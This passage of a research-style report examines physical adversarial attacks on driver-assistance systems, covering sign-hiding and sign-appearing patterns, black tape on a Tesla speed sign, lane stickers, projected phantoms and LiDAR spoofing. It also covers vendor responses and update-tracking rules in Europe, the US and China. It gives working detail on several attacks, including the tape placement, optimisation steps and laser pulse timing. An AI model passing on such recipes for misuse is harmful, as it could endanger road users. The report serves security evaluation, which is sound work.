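The formulas treat the segments as independent. Real segments share the same print, lighting and detector, so a pattern that works in one is more likely to work in the next. The table compares independence with the opposite extreme, in which an attack works in all five segments of an approach or in none.

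| Per-frame success rate | Hiding: independent segments | Hiding: all or none | Appearing: independent segments | Appearing: all or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 50% | 96.9% | 50% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 90% | 99.999% | 90% |

The true value probably lies between the two, so SysHA is likely too low for hiding attacks and SysAA too high for appearing attacks. Memory still favours appearing attacks unless success is perfectly correlated across segments.

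The result also depends heavily on $t$, which nobody has measured for these cars. The experiment showed only that one second is enough. For a hiding attack with a rate of 90% at 25 mph over 30 metres, SysHA is 75% if the car needs one second and 0.35% if it needs 0.05 seconds, about one camera frame. Wang and colleagues therefore average SysHA over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. This average is useful for comparing attacks, but it is not a forecast for a particular car.

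An approach at 5 mph takes five times as long as one at 25 mph, so the car has five times as many opportunities to store the sign. With $t$ at one second, the attack above would succeed in 75% of approaches at 25 mph but only 24% at 5 mph. By the study's formula, the slow driving on the parking roof made the hiding attacks seem less effective than they would be at normal road speeds. However, faster driving could blur the sign, which the formula does not account for.

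### Older results under the new measure

The team also printed stop-sign patterns for public detectors and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They first tested each attack with full access to its target detector: YOLOv2 for RP2, YOLOv3 for SIB and YOLOv5 for FTE. The table gives the per-frame success rate of each hiding attack by distance.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
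|---|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| SysHA | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

Even with full access, two of the three attacks are largely ineffective at some distances. FTE hardly works at 15 to 20 metres, where the detector found the sign in nearly every frame. A car that remembers signs would store it at that distance, so FTE's good results at closer range would come too late.

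Wang and colleagues describe the average rates as similar to those in the original papers, but FTE's average is 47.5%, compared with 98.8% in the original paper and 98.7% in their own check of the rebuilt attack. They do not explain the drop. One possible reason is the type of sign, since Jia and colleagues attacked a speed limit sign and this test used a stop sign. If FTE produces weak stop-sign patterns even for a detector it has full access to, its failures in the stop-sign tests of C1 and C2 are less surprising and can be explained without memory.

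Next came transfer to six other detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Faster R-CNN.

| Attack | Average per-frame success on the six detectors | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| Average | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The large differences between the published transfer rates disappeared in this test, which used the same conditions for all three attacks. RP2, which had the lowest published rate, did slightly better than the other two. Much of the apparent progress from RP2 to FTE may therefore have come from differences in the tests, such as the training data that FTE's four detectors shared.

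These averages also hide large differences between the detectors. If all six had RP2's average rate at each distance, the formula would give a SysHA of roughly 5%, well below the reported 14.5%. RP2 must therefore have worked at nearly all distances on some detectors and much less well on others. The cars differed even more, since two patterns always worked on C2 and none worked on any other car.

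### Whether memory explains the failures

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major factor in the low success rate on the cars. They point out that SysHA on the six detectors, at about 13%, is much closer to the 6.67% on the cars than the per-frame average is. This is weak support because SysHA has memory built into it, so the comparison shows only that memory could produce a low rate.

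The results for individual cars fit the explanation poorly. C1 had no lasting memory, so it should have been the easiest to fool, but it displayed the stop sign in all 18 attack runs. C2 was the only car that any pattern fooled, and it did remember signs, so a lack of memory cannot explain why it was more vulnerable than C1.

C1's result could still fit the explanation in two ways. The shortest wait in the experiment was 20 seconds, so C1 may remember signs for several seconds, which would help it during a normal approach. The scoring may also have mattered, because the team judged a stop-sign attack by whether the car could display the sign before passing it. If a brief display counted as a failed attack, C1 needed to detect the sign only once, just like a car that remembers it.

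C2 needed only one second to store a stop sign, and at 5 mph even the last 30 metres of the approach take 13 seconds. The two successful patterns must therefore have suppressed detection almost continuously, three times in a row. Memory does not protect against a pattern this effective. The team was surprised that a commercial system could be so much more vulnerable than public detectors. It suggests that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms or may be using an older model, but had no way to check either idea.

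The results for the speed limit signs on C2, C3 and C4 are consistent with memory but could also occur without it. The car ends up displaying the correct limit whether a pattern hides the sign for 90% of the approach or has no effect at all, and memory is responsible only in the first case.

A tester could use the memory experiment to separate these cases. They could show an altered sign to a parked car for one second at 40 metres, cover it, drive past, and then repeat this at 30, 20 and 10 metres. The display would show the distances at which the car had detected the sign. This would give something close to a success rate by distance for a closed system, but Wang and colleagues report the experiment only with clean signs.

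The overall result of the car test is statistically significant (p < 0.02), but the researchers could not calculate significance for individual combinations because each gave the same result in all three runs. They expected further runs to change little, since the car has many chances to detect the sign on every approach, although three failures cannot rule out an attack that works occasionally. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours per car, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

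Map data probably doesn't explain the failures. Some cars might combine camera readings with stored speed limits, but no map could have included temporary signs on a parking roof. The team also found no evidence in manuals or on company websites that any of the tested brands combine camera readings with other sources.

The study did not cover misclassification attacks like the one by Morgulis and colleagues. The effect of memory on these attacks would depend on which reading a car keeps when it reads a sign as 50 from far away and as 100 from nearby. The attack has to work at the greatest distance if the car keeps the first reading, but close to the sign if a later reading replaces it. Wang and colleagues leave this question to future work.

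### False signs

If memory matters as much as the formulas suggest, appearing attacks should be a bigger threat to production cars than hiding attacks. This reverses the usual ranking. With full access to the detector, SIB's hiding attack had about three times the per-frame success rate of its appearing attack, but under the new measure the appearing attack scores 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six other detectors, the appearing attack scores 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

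Some improvements to appearing attacks may also matter less than they seemed to. Zhao and colleagues proposed nesting one pattern for short distances inside another for long distances. When Wang and colleagues added this to RP2, the average per-frame rate rose by about 22%, from below 70% to above 80%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because RP2 without nesting already worked at least once in almost every approach.

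The four-car study did not test any appearing attacks on its cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with that study, tested a new one on two production cars from leading brands. The method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to create pictures that resemble advertising logos or graffiti but that a detector mistakes for a traffic sign. The paper reports a 97% success rate on the two cars, across two types of sign and several sign positions, and an average of 83.3% in its broader physical tests.

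Memory would explain the contrast with 6.67% if it helps appearing attacks and hinders hiding attacks. But the studies also differ in their methods, cars and signs, and a pattern that transfers very well would also score high on a car without memory. A fairer test would compare hiding and appearing patterns from the same method on the same cars. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for SIB on public detectors.

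An appearing attack also has to look harmless to people, since anyone can fool a car with a realistic copy of a stop sign. In a user study by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants took images from an earlier text-to-image attack for real traffic signs. They added steps to DiffSign to remove giveaways such as the word "STOP", and report that people found the results natural and inconspicuous. The 97% result is therefore serious only to the extent that drivers see a logo when the car detects a sign.

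Most of these car tests measured what the system recognised or displayed, not whether the car braked for a false sign or drove through a real one. Ma and colleagues examined the driving response on PASS, a separate platform for evaluating driving systems. DiffSign caused unnecessary emergency stops in every trial there, while the older attacks they used for comparison caused none.

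## Published attacks before and after a change of product

In 2019 and 2020, researchers published three well-known attacks on Tesla and Mobileye systems, using tape on a speed limit sign, stickers that imitate a lane marking, and projected images of people and signs. Each attack was tested on a product as it was at the time, and the vendor may have changed the product since. There is no good evidence that a vendor fixed the weakness behind any of the attacks. The best comparison of old and new hardware is for a different sensor, the laser scanner, where the leading attacks failed on newer scanners but a simpler one worked.

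### Black tape on a speed limit sign

In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* that a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign had made a Tesla accelerate towards 85 mph. (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems.) The researchers began by rebuilding published attacks on sign classifiers, including RP2, and testing them with a webcam and their own classifier. One set of stickers made the classifier label a stop sign "Added Lane". They then switched to speed limit signs because cars at the time did not act on stop signs. One attack that changed the classifier's reading from 35 to 45 also fooled three standard image classifiers.

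Next they tested signs altered with stickers against a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's first Autopilot hardware, whose camera system used the EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye, a major supplier of driver-assistance cameras. The stickers worked almost immediately, and the Model X read the 35 mph sign as 85. To find out when the attack would fail, the researchers reduced the four stickers to one piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, and the camera still read the sign as 85.

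This strip of tape makes a 3 look more like an 8. It was designed without an optimiser, and anyone can copy it without code or a good printer, so a re-test should be easy. However, a vendor could train a new model on taped 3s without making it resistant to other stickers.

The misreading mattered because Tesla's cruise control could adopt the speed limit as its target speed. When the driver tapped the lever twice, the car began to accelerate. McAfee thought this was possible only with the first version of the feature. The driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. MIT Technology Review reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but 50 mph is the difference between the two speed limits. Stumpf (2020) reports in *Here’s What’s Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* that the test in the video stops at 50 mph. He adds that the tape would not make a Tesla drive into stopped traffic,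 because the cruise control also responds to the car in front.

McAfee informed Tesla on September 27, 2019, and Mobileye on October 3. Both vendors thanked the researchers, but neither planned to change the existing platform. Mobileye said its newer cameras already handled such cases.

Mobileye also objected to calling this an attack. Its spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could make a person read 85 too. The spokesperson added that the company had not designed the camera for autonomous driving, and that autonomous cars would check camera readings against other information, such as maps. McAfee, however, says many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. Neither company cited a test of what drivers read. The camera makes an error that people do not if most drivers read 35, but if many read 85, the tape is closer to a forged sign, and the better protection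 is to check whether the limit is plausible for that road.

The researchers also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, and the attack did not appear to work. They called this testing "very limited", and their post does not give the car's model or the number of runs. MIT Technology Review mentions several newer camera versions that resisted the attack in preliminary tests, but McAfee describes only one car. The result is consistent with Mobileye's statement about its newer cameras, but it does not show what made the difference or whether stickers designed for the newer camera would work.

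Tesla stopped installing Mobileye cameras in October 2016, after a public split between the companies. This was three years before Tesla heard about the tape, so the change of supplier was not a response to the attack. McAfee noted that the newest Teslas did not appear to read traffic signs at all. Such a car would have passed the tape test only because it lacked the function. If Tesla later added sign reading, the earlier result would not apply and someone would have to repeat the test.

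Teslas with the vulnerable camera stayed on the road, and their owners could not easily upgrade because the next generation used very different hardware. Stumpf estimated that there were about 50,000 of these cars. Audi, Mazda and Nissan had also sold cars with the EyeQ3, and as of February 2020 he knew of no similar test on them. He estimated that up to 5.7 million vehicles had this chip by subtracting the 3 million vehicles that used Mobileye products in 2014 from the 8.7 million chips shipped by 2018. That estimate is doubtful because McAfee put the number of vehicles with Mobileye cameras at over 40 million in early 2020.

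### Lane stickers on one software version

Later cars had a different computer and cameras, and researchers found other ways to fool them. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports tests on a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The lab's researchers had found a software flaw that gave them full control of the Autopilot computer, so they could feed it their own images and read the output of its neural networks.

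They first attacked the automatic wipers, which Tesla controls with a neural network that looks for water on the windshield. They could not compute gradients on this network, so they used a search method called particle swarm optimisation:

1. They generated 50 random noise patterns, added each to a camera image, and had the car score how likely rain was.
2. They moved each pattern towards the best version of itself so far and towards the best pattern in the whole swarm.
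3. They repeated this until the score stopped rising.

The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, well above the team's threshold of about 0.25, though the altered image looked almost the same to a person. An attacker cannot change every pixel that a camera sees, so for the physical attack the team put a television in the camera's view. They displayed a texture that resembles stone or water, optimised using the car's response, and the wipers started even though the windshield was dry.

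The researchers then tried to make the car fail to detect a lane marking. This worked on the road only with patches around the line, which they considered too conspicuous. They concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, probably because the company had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

A system that recognises faint and broken lines might also accept a false one, so the team reversed the attack and placed a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, steering itself, mistook them for a continuation of the line on its right and drove into the oncoming lane. The report does not give the number of attempts, so the experiment shows that the error was possible but not how often it would happen. An update that helps a car find worn markings could also make this attack easier.

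Tencent Keen Security Lab included Tesla's replies on the web page announcing its results. Tesla said that drivers would not face a television in front of the windshield, and that the automatic wiper setting was still in beta. It called the lane stickers "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. Elon Musk called the research "solid work", according to the South China Morning Post. InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reports that Tesla said the report did not qualify for a reward under its programme for reporting security flaws.

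Tesla did not deny in any of these replies that the car misread the stickers. It argued about the consequences and did not announce a change to lane recognition. The researchers had also used a wireless gamepad to take over the steering through the compromised computer. In response to that finding, however, Tesla said it had fixed the main vulnerability with security updates in 2017 and 2018. The researchers list their method of gaining control of the computer as fixed in software version 2018.24.

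Tesla had therefore already replaced the tested software when the report appeared in March 2019, but the public record does not show whether the stickers still worked on the newer release. *Too Good to Be Safe*, a later paper by Jing, Tang and colleagues, several of them from the same lab, describes a systematic search for markings that drivers would hardly notice but that the car would accept as a lane. The team compared five search methods, of which particle swarm optimisation did best, and again misled a Model S. This makes the original finding more credible, but the car had the same hardware and software version, 2018.6.1, so the paper does not show whether the attack works on later versions.

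The researchers had a practical reason to stay with the old version. The sticker attack itself does not require control of the car's computer, but they used that control to see how the network responded to each candidate attack. Tesla's fix for the software flaw removed this access, which made the cars more secure against intruders but probably also made it harder for outsiders to check whether the lane weakness remained.

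### Projected people and signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) attacked driver-assistance systems without stickers, using a projector or a digital screen to show pictures of people and road signs, which they call phantoms. These are appearing attacks, but the pictures contain no computed pattern. A Tesla Model X braked when the researchers projected a pedestrian onto the road, and stopped in the middle of the road when they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. The Mobileye 630, a warning system that owners can add to an existing car, displayed false notifications for projected signs.

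In another experiment, the researchers projected lane markings that veered to the other side of the road, and the Tesla followed them towards oncoming traffic. Vumetric's news digest *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* (February 2020) describes this test on a car with hardware 2.5, the same generation that the lane stickers had fooled.

Accounts differ on how long a phantom has to be visible. According to the researchers' project page, a stop sign on a billboard stopped the Tesla after 125 milliseconds. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives 420 milliseconds for fooling the Tesla reliably and 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device. Both could be right if the shorter flash worked on the Tesla only sometimes. Anyone who repeats the test on a newer car should try both durations, since a failure at 125 milliseconds could come from the short exposure.

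By October 2020, Nassi and colleagues had also fooled a Tesla with hardware 3, which Tesla had developed in-house. Of the three camera attacks, this is the only one reported to work on a newer generation of the same product line. The new computer did not remove the weakness. It may have reduced it, but their summary does not compare how easily a phantom fooled each generation.

Nassi and colleagues informed both vendors in emails from May to October. Tesla told them it would not comment, according to Vumetric. Neither company answered WIRED's questions for *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. The researchers argue that phantoms are "definitely not bugs" that a vendor could patch with an extra rule. In their view, the object detectors had never learned to tell real objects from pictures of them. They suspect that Tesla deliberately lets the car react to something that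 only the camera detects. If so, a stricter rule might make the car ignore a real pedestrian whom the radar had missed.

They also built a countermeasure, which uses four small neural networks to judge a detected object's light, context, surface and depth. In their evaluation, it recognised 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. This suggests that a fix was feasible, but it does not show whether either vendor made one.

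Another paper from the group, presented at a workshop in February 2021, looks like a follow-up. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, in *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*, drove a Renault with a Mobileye 630 PRO past projected signs at about 25 km/h and varied one condition at a time:

- The system missed signs less than 16 cm across, and detected larger ones from about 5 to 16 metres away.
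- It accepted speed limit signs in the wrong colours but rejected all seven wrong shapes.
- A projection of 100 milliseconds was enough, and shorter ones failed.
- In 20 drives for every hour of the day, the attack worked at all hours but did best in the evening and at night.

The researchers also projected 21 speed limits, most of which appear on no real sign. They conclude that such signs are effective at misleading the system, but it ignored 15 of the 21. It read the limit of 5 correctly, rounded three others down to a multiple of ten, such as 71 to 70, and displayed both 180 and 190 as 110. In a final demonstration, they mounted the projector on a drone and made the system display a limit of 90 km/h on a city road with a limit of 30.

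These tests give more detail about the conditions for success than the other camera studies do. They answer part of the criticism from Jing and colleagues, who wrote that phantoms work only in the dark and that drivers easily notice them. But they probably do not count as a later re-test, because the experiments were likely run well before the paper was published. The paper proposes hiding a sign in a billboard advertisement as future work, although the group had already published that attack in 2020, and it cites a web page that the researchers consulted in May 2019. The paper also gives no software version for the Mobileye device.

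### Old and new laser scanners

Unlike these teams, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) ran the same set of tests on old and new products in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. They tested LiDAR sensors, which measure distances with laser pulses and which nearly all robotaxi services rely on. In the attacks described so far, the attacker places an object in the scene, whereas in LiDAR spoofing the attacker fires a laser at the sensor. The aims are similar, either to make a false object appear (injection) or to hide a real one (removal).

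A LiDAR fires a pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates the distance from the delay:

$$r=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2}$$

Here $r$ is the distance, $c$ is the speed of light, and $\Delta t$ is the time between firing and return. Each measurement gives one point, and many pulses in different directions produce a three-dimensional point cloud. To create a false point 10 metres away, an attacker's pulse has to arrive about 67 nanoseconds after the LiDAR fires. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres.

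In a synchronised attack, the attacker observes the LiDAR with a light sensor, predicts its next pulses and times the false returns to match. An asynchronous attack does not predict the pulses. The table shows what each type had achieved.

| Attack | Synchronised | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relay of the LiDAR's own pulses (2015) | No | At least 200 false points, but never closer than the attacker or in another direction |
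| Continuous strong laser (2017) | No | Hid a 41 by 42 cm metal plate for less than 4 seconds |
| Injection with timed pulses (2017–2022) | Yes | About 10 false points at first, later about 200 |
| Removal with timed pulses | Yes | Removed about 4,000 points |
| High-frequency removal, introduced by Sato and colleagues | No | Removed over 5,000 points in an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to hide five cars |

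Earlier studies of synchronised attacks had tested only the Velodyne VLP-16 or relied on results from it. Sato and colleagues tested nine LiDARs from two generations. Newer models put the electronics on a single chip, which allows features such as random variation in pulse timing. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which gives the LiDAR's pulses a recognisable signature. These features help prevent interference between nearby LiDARs, and researchers had also proposed them as defences against spoofing.

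Earlier studies of injection had generally assumed that an attacker could produce any chosen pattern of points, but none had clearly demonstrated it. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected over 6,000 points into the VLP-16, the sensor that earlier studies had all used, in the shapes of text, a car and a person. An attacker with this much control can draw a complete car and does not need to exploit a weakness in the object detector. But this was feasible only on the VLP-16 and not on the other eight LiDARs tested, so the attack was much less general than earlier studies had assumed.

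Random timing explains much of this. If a LiDAR delays each pulse by an unpredictable amount of up to 200 nanoseconds, false points meant to form the back of a car are scattered over a depth of 30 metres. The latest synchronised removal attack failed on the newer LiDARs because it also depends on predicting the pulses.

Sato and colleagues developed a removal attack that does not need to predict when the LiDAR will fire. Their high-frequency removal attack fires pulses much faster than the LiDAR does. For example, at 5 million pulses per second, a false pulse arrives every 200 nanoseconds no matter when the LiDAR fires, so random timing gives little protection. The false returns drown out the real reflections and scatter the points, and the object detector no longer finds the object. The team reports that this attack was about as capable in practice as the older removal attack. Anyone who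 had repeated only the previously published attacks might have concluded that newer LiDARs were safe from removal.

In a sense, this was a return to an earlier idea, because the continuous laser of 2017 had not needed synchronisation either, though it needed about ten times the average power for a similar effect. Researchers had meanwhile concentrated on synchronised attacks, which worked well on the predictable VLP-16. Testing on a single sensor therefore exaggerated how widely those attacks applied and drew attention away from the unsynchronised attacks that would work on its successors.

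The object detector also mattered. Sato and colleagues attacked three major types of detector, trained on five datasets, and found that the training data could change how robust the same design appeared. Pavlitska and colleagues found the same with small sign classifiers.

Hayakawa, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *An Adaptive High Frequency Removal Attack to Bypass Pulse Fingerprinting*, adapted the new attack to LiDARs that check for a signature. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested LiDAR spoofing on a moving vehicle. They ran removal tests at night on a private road, at 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. The vehicle carried a VLP-32c, a first-generation LiDAR, so those tests are better evidence about driving than about newer sensors.

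*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) still describes high-frequency removal as one of the most effective attacks, and considers earlier countermeasures insufficient to prevent serious failures such as undetected pedestrians. The attack turns the point cloud into near-random noise, leaving little from which software could recover the scene. The paper therefore uses the full waveform of the returning light, which the sensor records before calculating any points.

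### Repaired, replaced or not tested again

The table includes the takeover of Tesla's steering for comparison, although it was a conventional software attack.

| Attack | Original target | Vendor's answer | Later product | Who tested again, and the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape on a 35 mph sign | 2016 Teslas with Mobileye EyeQ3 | No plans to change this platform | Newer Mobileye camera | McAfee, on one 2020 car: no misreading, very limited testing |
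| Lane stickers | Tesla Model S, hardware 2.5, software 2018.6.1 | Not a real-world concern | Software 2018.24 and later | Jing and colleagues, on the original version only: still worked |
| Steering takeover | Same Model S | Fixed with security updates | Software 2018.24 | Tencent Keen Security Lab lists its method of gaining control as fixed |
| Phantoms | Tesla Model X, hardware 2.5; Mobileye 630 | No comment | Tesla hardware 3 | Nassi and colleagues: still worked |
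| Synchronised LiDAR removal | First-generation LiDAR | Not applicable | Newer LiDARs | Sato and colleagues: old attack failed, high-frequency attack worked |

The steering takeover is the only case with a documented repair. The researchers and Tesla agree that the company fixed the flaw, and the researchers name a software version in which their method no longer works. Such agreement is easier to reach for a conventional software flaw. Tesla did not accept that the lane stickers were a safety problem, so it had nothing comparable to fix.

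Replacing a component can stop an attack from working even if nobody intended it to. Tesla changed its camera supplier long before it learned of the tape attack, and LiDAR manufacturers had reasons other than spoofing to vary the timing of their pulses. The replacement protects only people who have the new product, so an owner of a 2016 Tesla still had the old camera after the newer one passed its test.

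The lane-sticker attack is the clearest example of one that nobody seems to have retested, at least on a newer version. The same is true of the tape attack on other brands with the EyeQ3. The researchers who did retest one of the camera attacks either belonged to the group that discovered it or worked with its members. Such a team knows how to make the attack work, so its failures are more informative, but an independent team would be more likely to notice if the original success had depended on an unreported detail.

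## What is recorded when a vendor updates a model

A researcher who wants to repeat an attack after an update has to know that the update happened and which model the product now runs. Carmakers keep records of this, and rules in Europe, the United States and China require some of those records. But the detailed records mostly go to authorities, and an outsider who learns that a car's software has changed can rarely tell whether the car's response to a published attack has changed. Versions are easier to identify for open-source driving software and for AI models that companies host online, though a company can permanently withdraw a hosted model.

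### How an update reaches a car

An over-the-air (OTA) update typically goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer puts the new software into a package and signs it digitally, so that the car can check where it came from.
2. The car downloads the package over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection and checks the signature.
3. The owner sees a message, agrees to the installation and leaves the car parked while it runs.
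4. The car restarts and displays a new version number, often with a short list of changes.

In slides on the UN rules for updates, the Italian company Intecs Solutions (2021) adds that a car must have enough power before starting an update and must restore its functions if the update fails.

The version number usually refers to the whole package, so two packages with different numbers may contain the same neural network for reading signs. If the list of changes includes "improved traffic sign recognition", the manufacturer may have trained the network on more worn signs, changed its confidence threshold, or added signs with stickers to the training images. Each of these could affect a published attack differently, and the owner cannot tell which change the manufacturer made.

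In this report, a silent update is one that the vendor describes in too little detail for anyone to tell whether it affects a published attack, even if the vendor announces the update.

Keeping an old version is also difficult. Owners can often postpone an update, but they then go without its security fixes, and researchers who rent a car get whatever version is on it. After an update, reinstalling the old version is usually impossible because the manufacturer decides which package a car can download. The signature check that keeps attackers out also stops researchers from installing software of their choice.

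### Europe's software numbers

In Europe, an authority has to approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A later update may make a car differ from the type the authority approved. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, addresses this problem and has been in force since January 22, 2021. According to the software company itemis, the EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

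The regulation uses an RX Software Identification Number (RXSWIN), where X is the number of another UN regulation. The manufacturer assigns it to the software relevant to approval under that regulation. Intecs Solutions notes that the numbers must be protected and readable from the vehicle.

A researcher could therefore compare the numbers before and after an update, but the comparison would not reliably show whether the sign detector had changed. A new number may reflect a change in some other part of the approved software. As itemis explains, the manufacturer must also assess whether each update changes an approved state, so a retrained detector that does not affect the approval could keep its number.

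The manufacturer's assessment would be more useful than the number. But according to Haldex's *What is R156?*, a supplier's guide to the regulation, manufacturers give this evidence to technical authorities for approvals, market surveillance, recalls and inspections. A researcher would need the authority or the manufacturer to share it.

UN working groups have been revising the system. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an August 2025 proposal to change the RXSWIN rules as under formal review. One paper in the discussion, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, proposes that manufacturers should no longer have to declare every change of software version, because they would already declare the versions for each regulation.

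In February 2026, France presented a plan to extend RXSWIN provisions to other UN regulations, but the carmakers' international association doubted that this would add much, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026). A task force was still discussing how to apply the numbers across regulations that spring. Wider use would make changes to approved software easier to notice, but an RXSWIN would not describe what had changed.

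### Recalls in the United States

American recall law applies when a car has a safety defect, and a 2021 dispute with Tesla shows how it treats updates. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices for its Autopilot system* (2021) reports that NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened an investigation that August after reports of Teslas crashing into emergency vehicles stopped on highways. In late September, Tesla sent some of its cars an update meant to help Autopilot detect the flashing lights of emergency vehicles in the dark.

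In a letter of October 12, NHTSA (2021) asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall for the update and, if not, on what grounds. A manufacturer must notify the agency of a safety defect within five working days after it knew, or should have known, about it. According to the letter, this also applies when the manufacturer fixes the defect with an over-the-air update.

NHTSA asked Tesla for:

- the date, description and identifier of every release of the update, including any in "shadow mode", in which software typically runs in the background without controlling the car;
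- the models that had received it, and the reasons why other cars could not;
- an assessment, for each crash under investigation, of whether the update would have changed its timing or outcome.

A researcher who wanted to repeat an attack after an update would need almost the same information. In its last request, NHTSA asks for a comparison of the old and new software in the same situation. The agency could enforce its requests with fines of up to $22,992 per violation per day, which an outside researcher cannot do. Tesla could also ask the agency to keep commercial information confidential, and submit a redacted version along with the full one.

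A recall notice could publicly record that a manufacturer had repaired a particular weakness, but only if the manufacturer or NHTSA considered the weakness a safety defect. A company that dismisses a weakness, as Tesla did with the lane stickers, could retrain its network without filing anything, unless NHTSA disagreed.

### China's notice to owners

China requires manufacturers to tell owners more. On February 25, 2025, its industry ministry (MIIT) and its market regulator (SAMR) issued a joint notice on cars with driver assistance and over-the-air updates. The law firm CMS describes it in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*. The notice divides updates into four classes:

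| Type of update | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged | File a record of the update before releasing it |
| Changes the main technical parameters | Obtain a permit for the product change and file a record first |
| Concerns autonomous driving functions | Obtain a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars |

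The main technical parameters now include details of perception, positioning and driver assistance. A sign detector retrained for the same camera and functions would probably belong in the first row, because retraining need not change any of the listed parameters. Manufacturers file their records with both MIIT and SAMR. SAMR reviews them, partly to stop companies from using updates to hide defects.

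Before an update, the manufacturer must tell users the update's purpose, what will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. Users must confirm the update, and the manufacturer must report the result afterwards. The technical guidelines annexed to the notice, published on gov.cn, also require manufacturers of cars with driver assistance to have a system for informing at least the driver.

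A manufacturer that changed the software without telling anyone would therefore violate the notice. An update described only as "improved traffic sign recognition" could still comply, since the phrase gives both a purpose and a change. CMS also points out that the notice has no penalties of its own. Under the general recall rules, a company that fails to file required information and ignores an order to correct this faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan.

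In August 2025, SAMR published a draft that would ban updates without prior filing (Ge, 2025, *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*). By July 2026, according to China Electronics News, China had issued a standard for software updates. The newspaper also described a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance that combines track tests, road tests and document checks. A regulator could learn from such tests how a new version behaves, but an outsider would learn how it responds to a sign attack only if the tests included one and the results were public.

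### Cars that researchers agree not to name

Sometimes a researcher does not know which car to test. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars in their study before publishing the results, and agreed not to reveal which cars these were. They say they tested four of the following five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

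Withholding C2's real name was reasonable because two printed patterns had reliably fooled it, and anyone with a printer could have used the name to choose which cars to target. The manufacturer also got time to respond.

But the agreement also prevents other researchers from checking whether the manufacturer responded. A second team could try to identify C2 by showing clean signs to all five cars, since it was the only tested car that read both stop signs and speed limits. This might not work, because the fifth car may also read both, and updates may have added new signs to the others. If the patterns then failed on all five cars, the team could not tell whether the manufacturer had repaired C2 or the test was faulty.

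Only the original researchers and the manufacturer know which car to re-test, and the manufacturer has little reason to publish the result. The researchers could deposit a sealed record of the car, its software version and the patterns, and open it after an agreed period. This would delay an independent re-test but still make one possible.

The car that Jia and colleagues tested in 2022 also remains unnamed. Its manufacturer may have changed the software several times since, but nobody outside the original team can test whether the changes made a difference.

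### Software that anyone can keep

Open-source driver assistance avoids most of these problems. The best-known example is comma.ai's openpilot, which drivers can add to many ordinary cars. Its developers publish the code and the trained driving model, so a researcher can save one release and compare it with later ones.

Suppose a pattern on the road makes one release steer towards the wrong lane. A researcher who has recorded the camera video can run the next five releases on it and find the one in which the response changes. Only the software differs between runs, as in the Illinois team's use of the original RP2 videos. The researcher can then check what the developers changed in that release. If they replaced only the driving model, the new model is the cause. If they also changed the code around it, running the old model with the new code may show which change was responsible, provided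 the two are compatible.

Recorded video can't show how the camera's view would change if a new release steered the car differently, because the recording continues along the original path. The comparison is therefore reliable only for the first reaction to a pattern. Testing the rest of the manoeuvre requires a simulator or a new drive.

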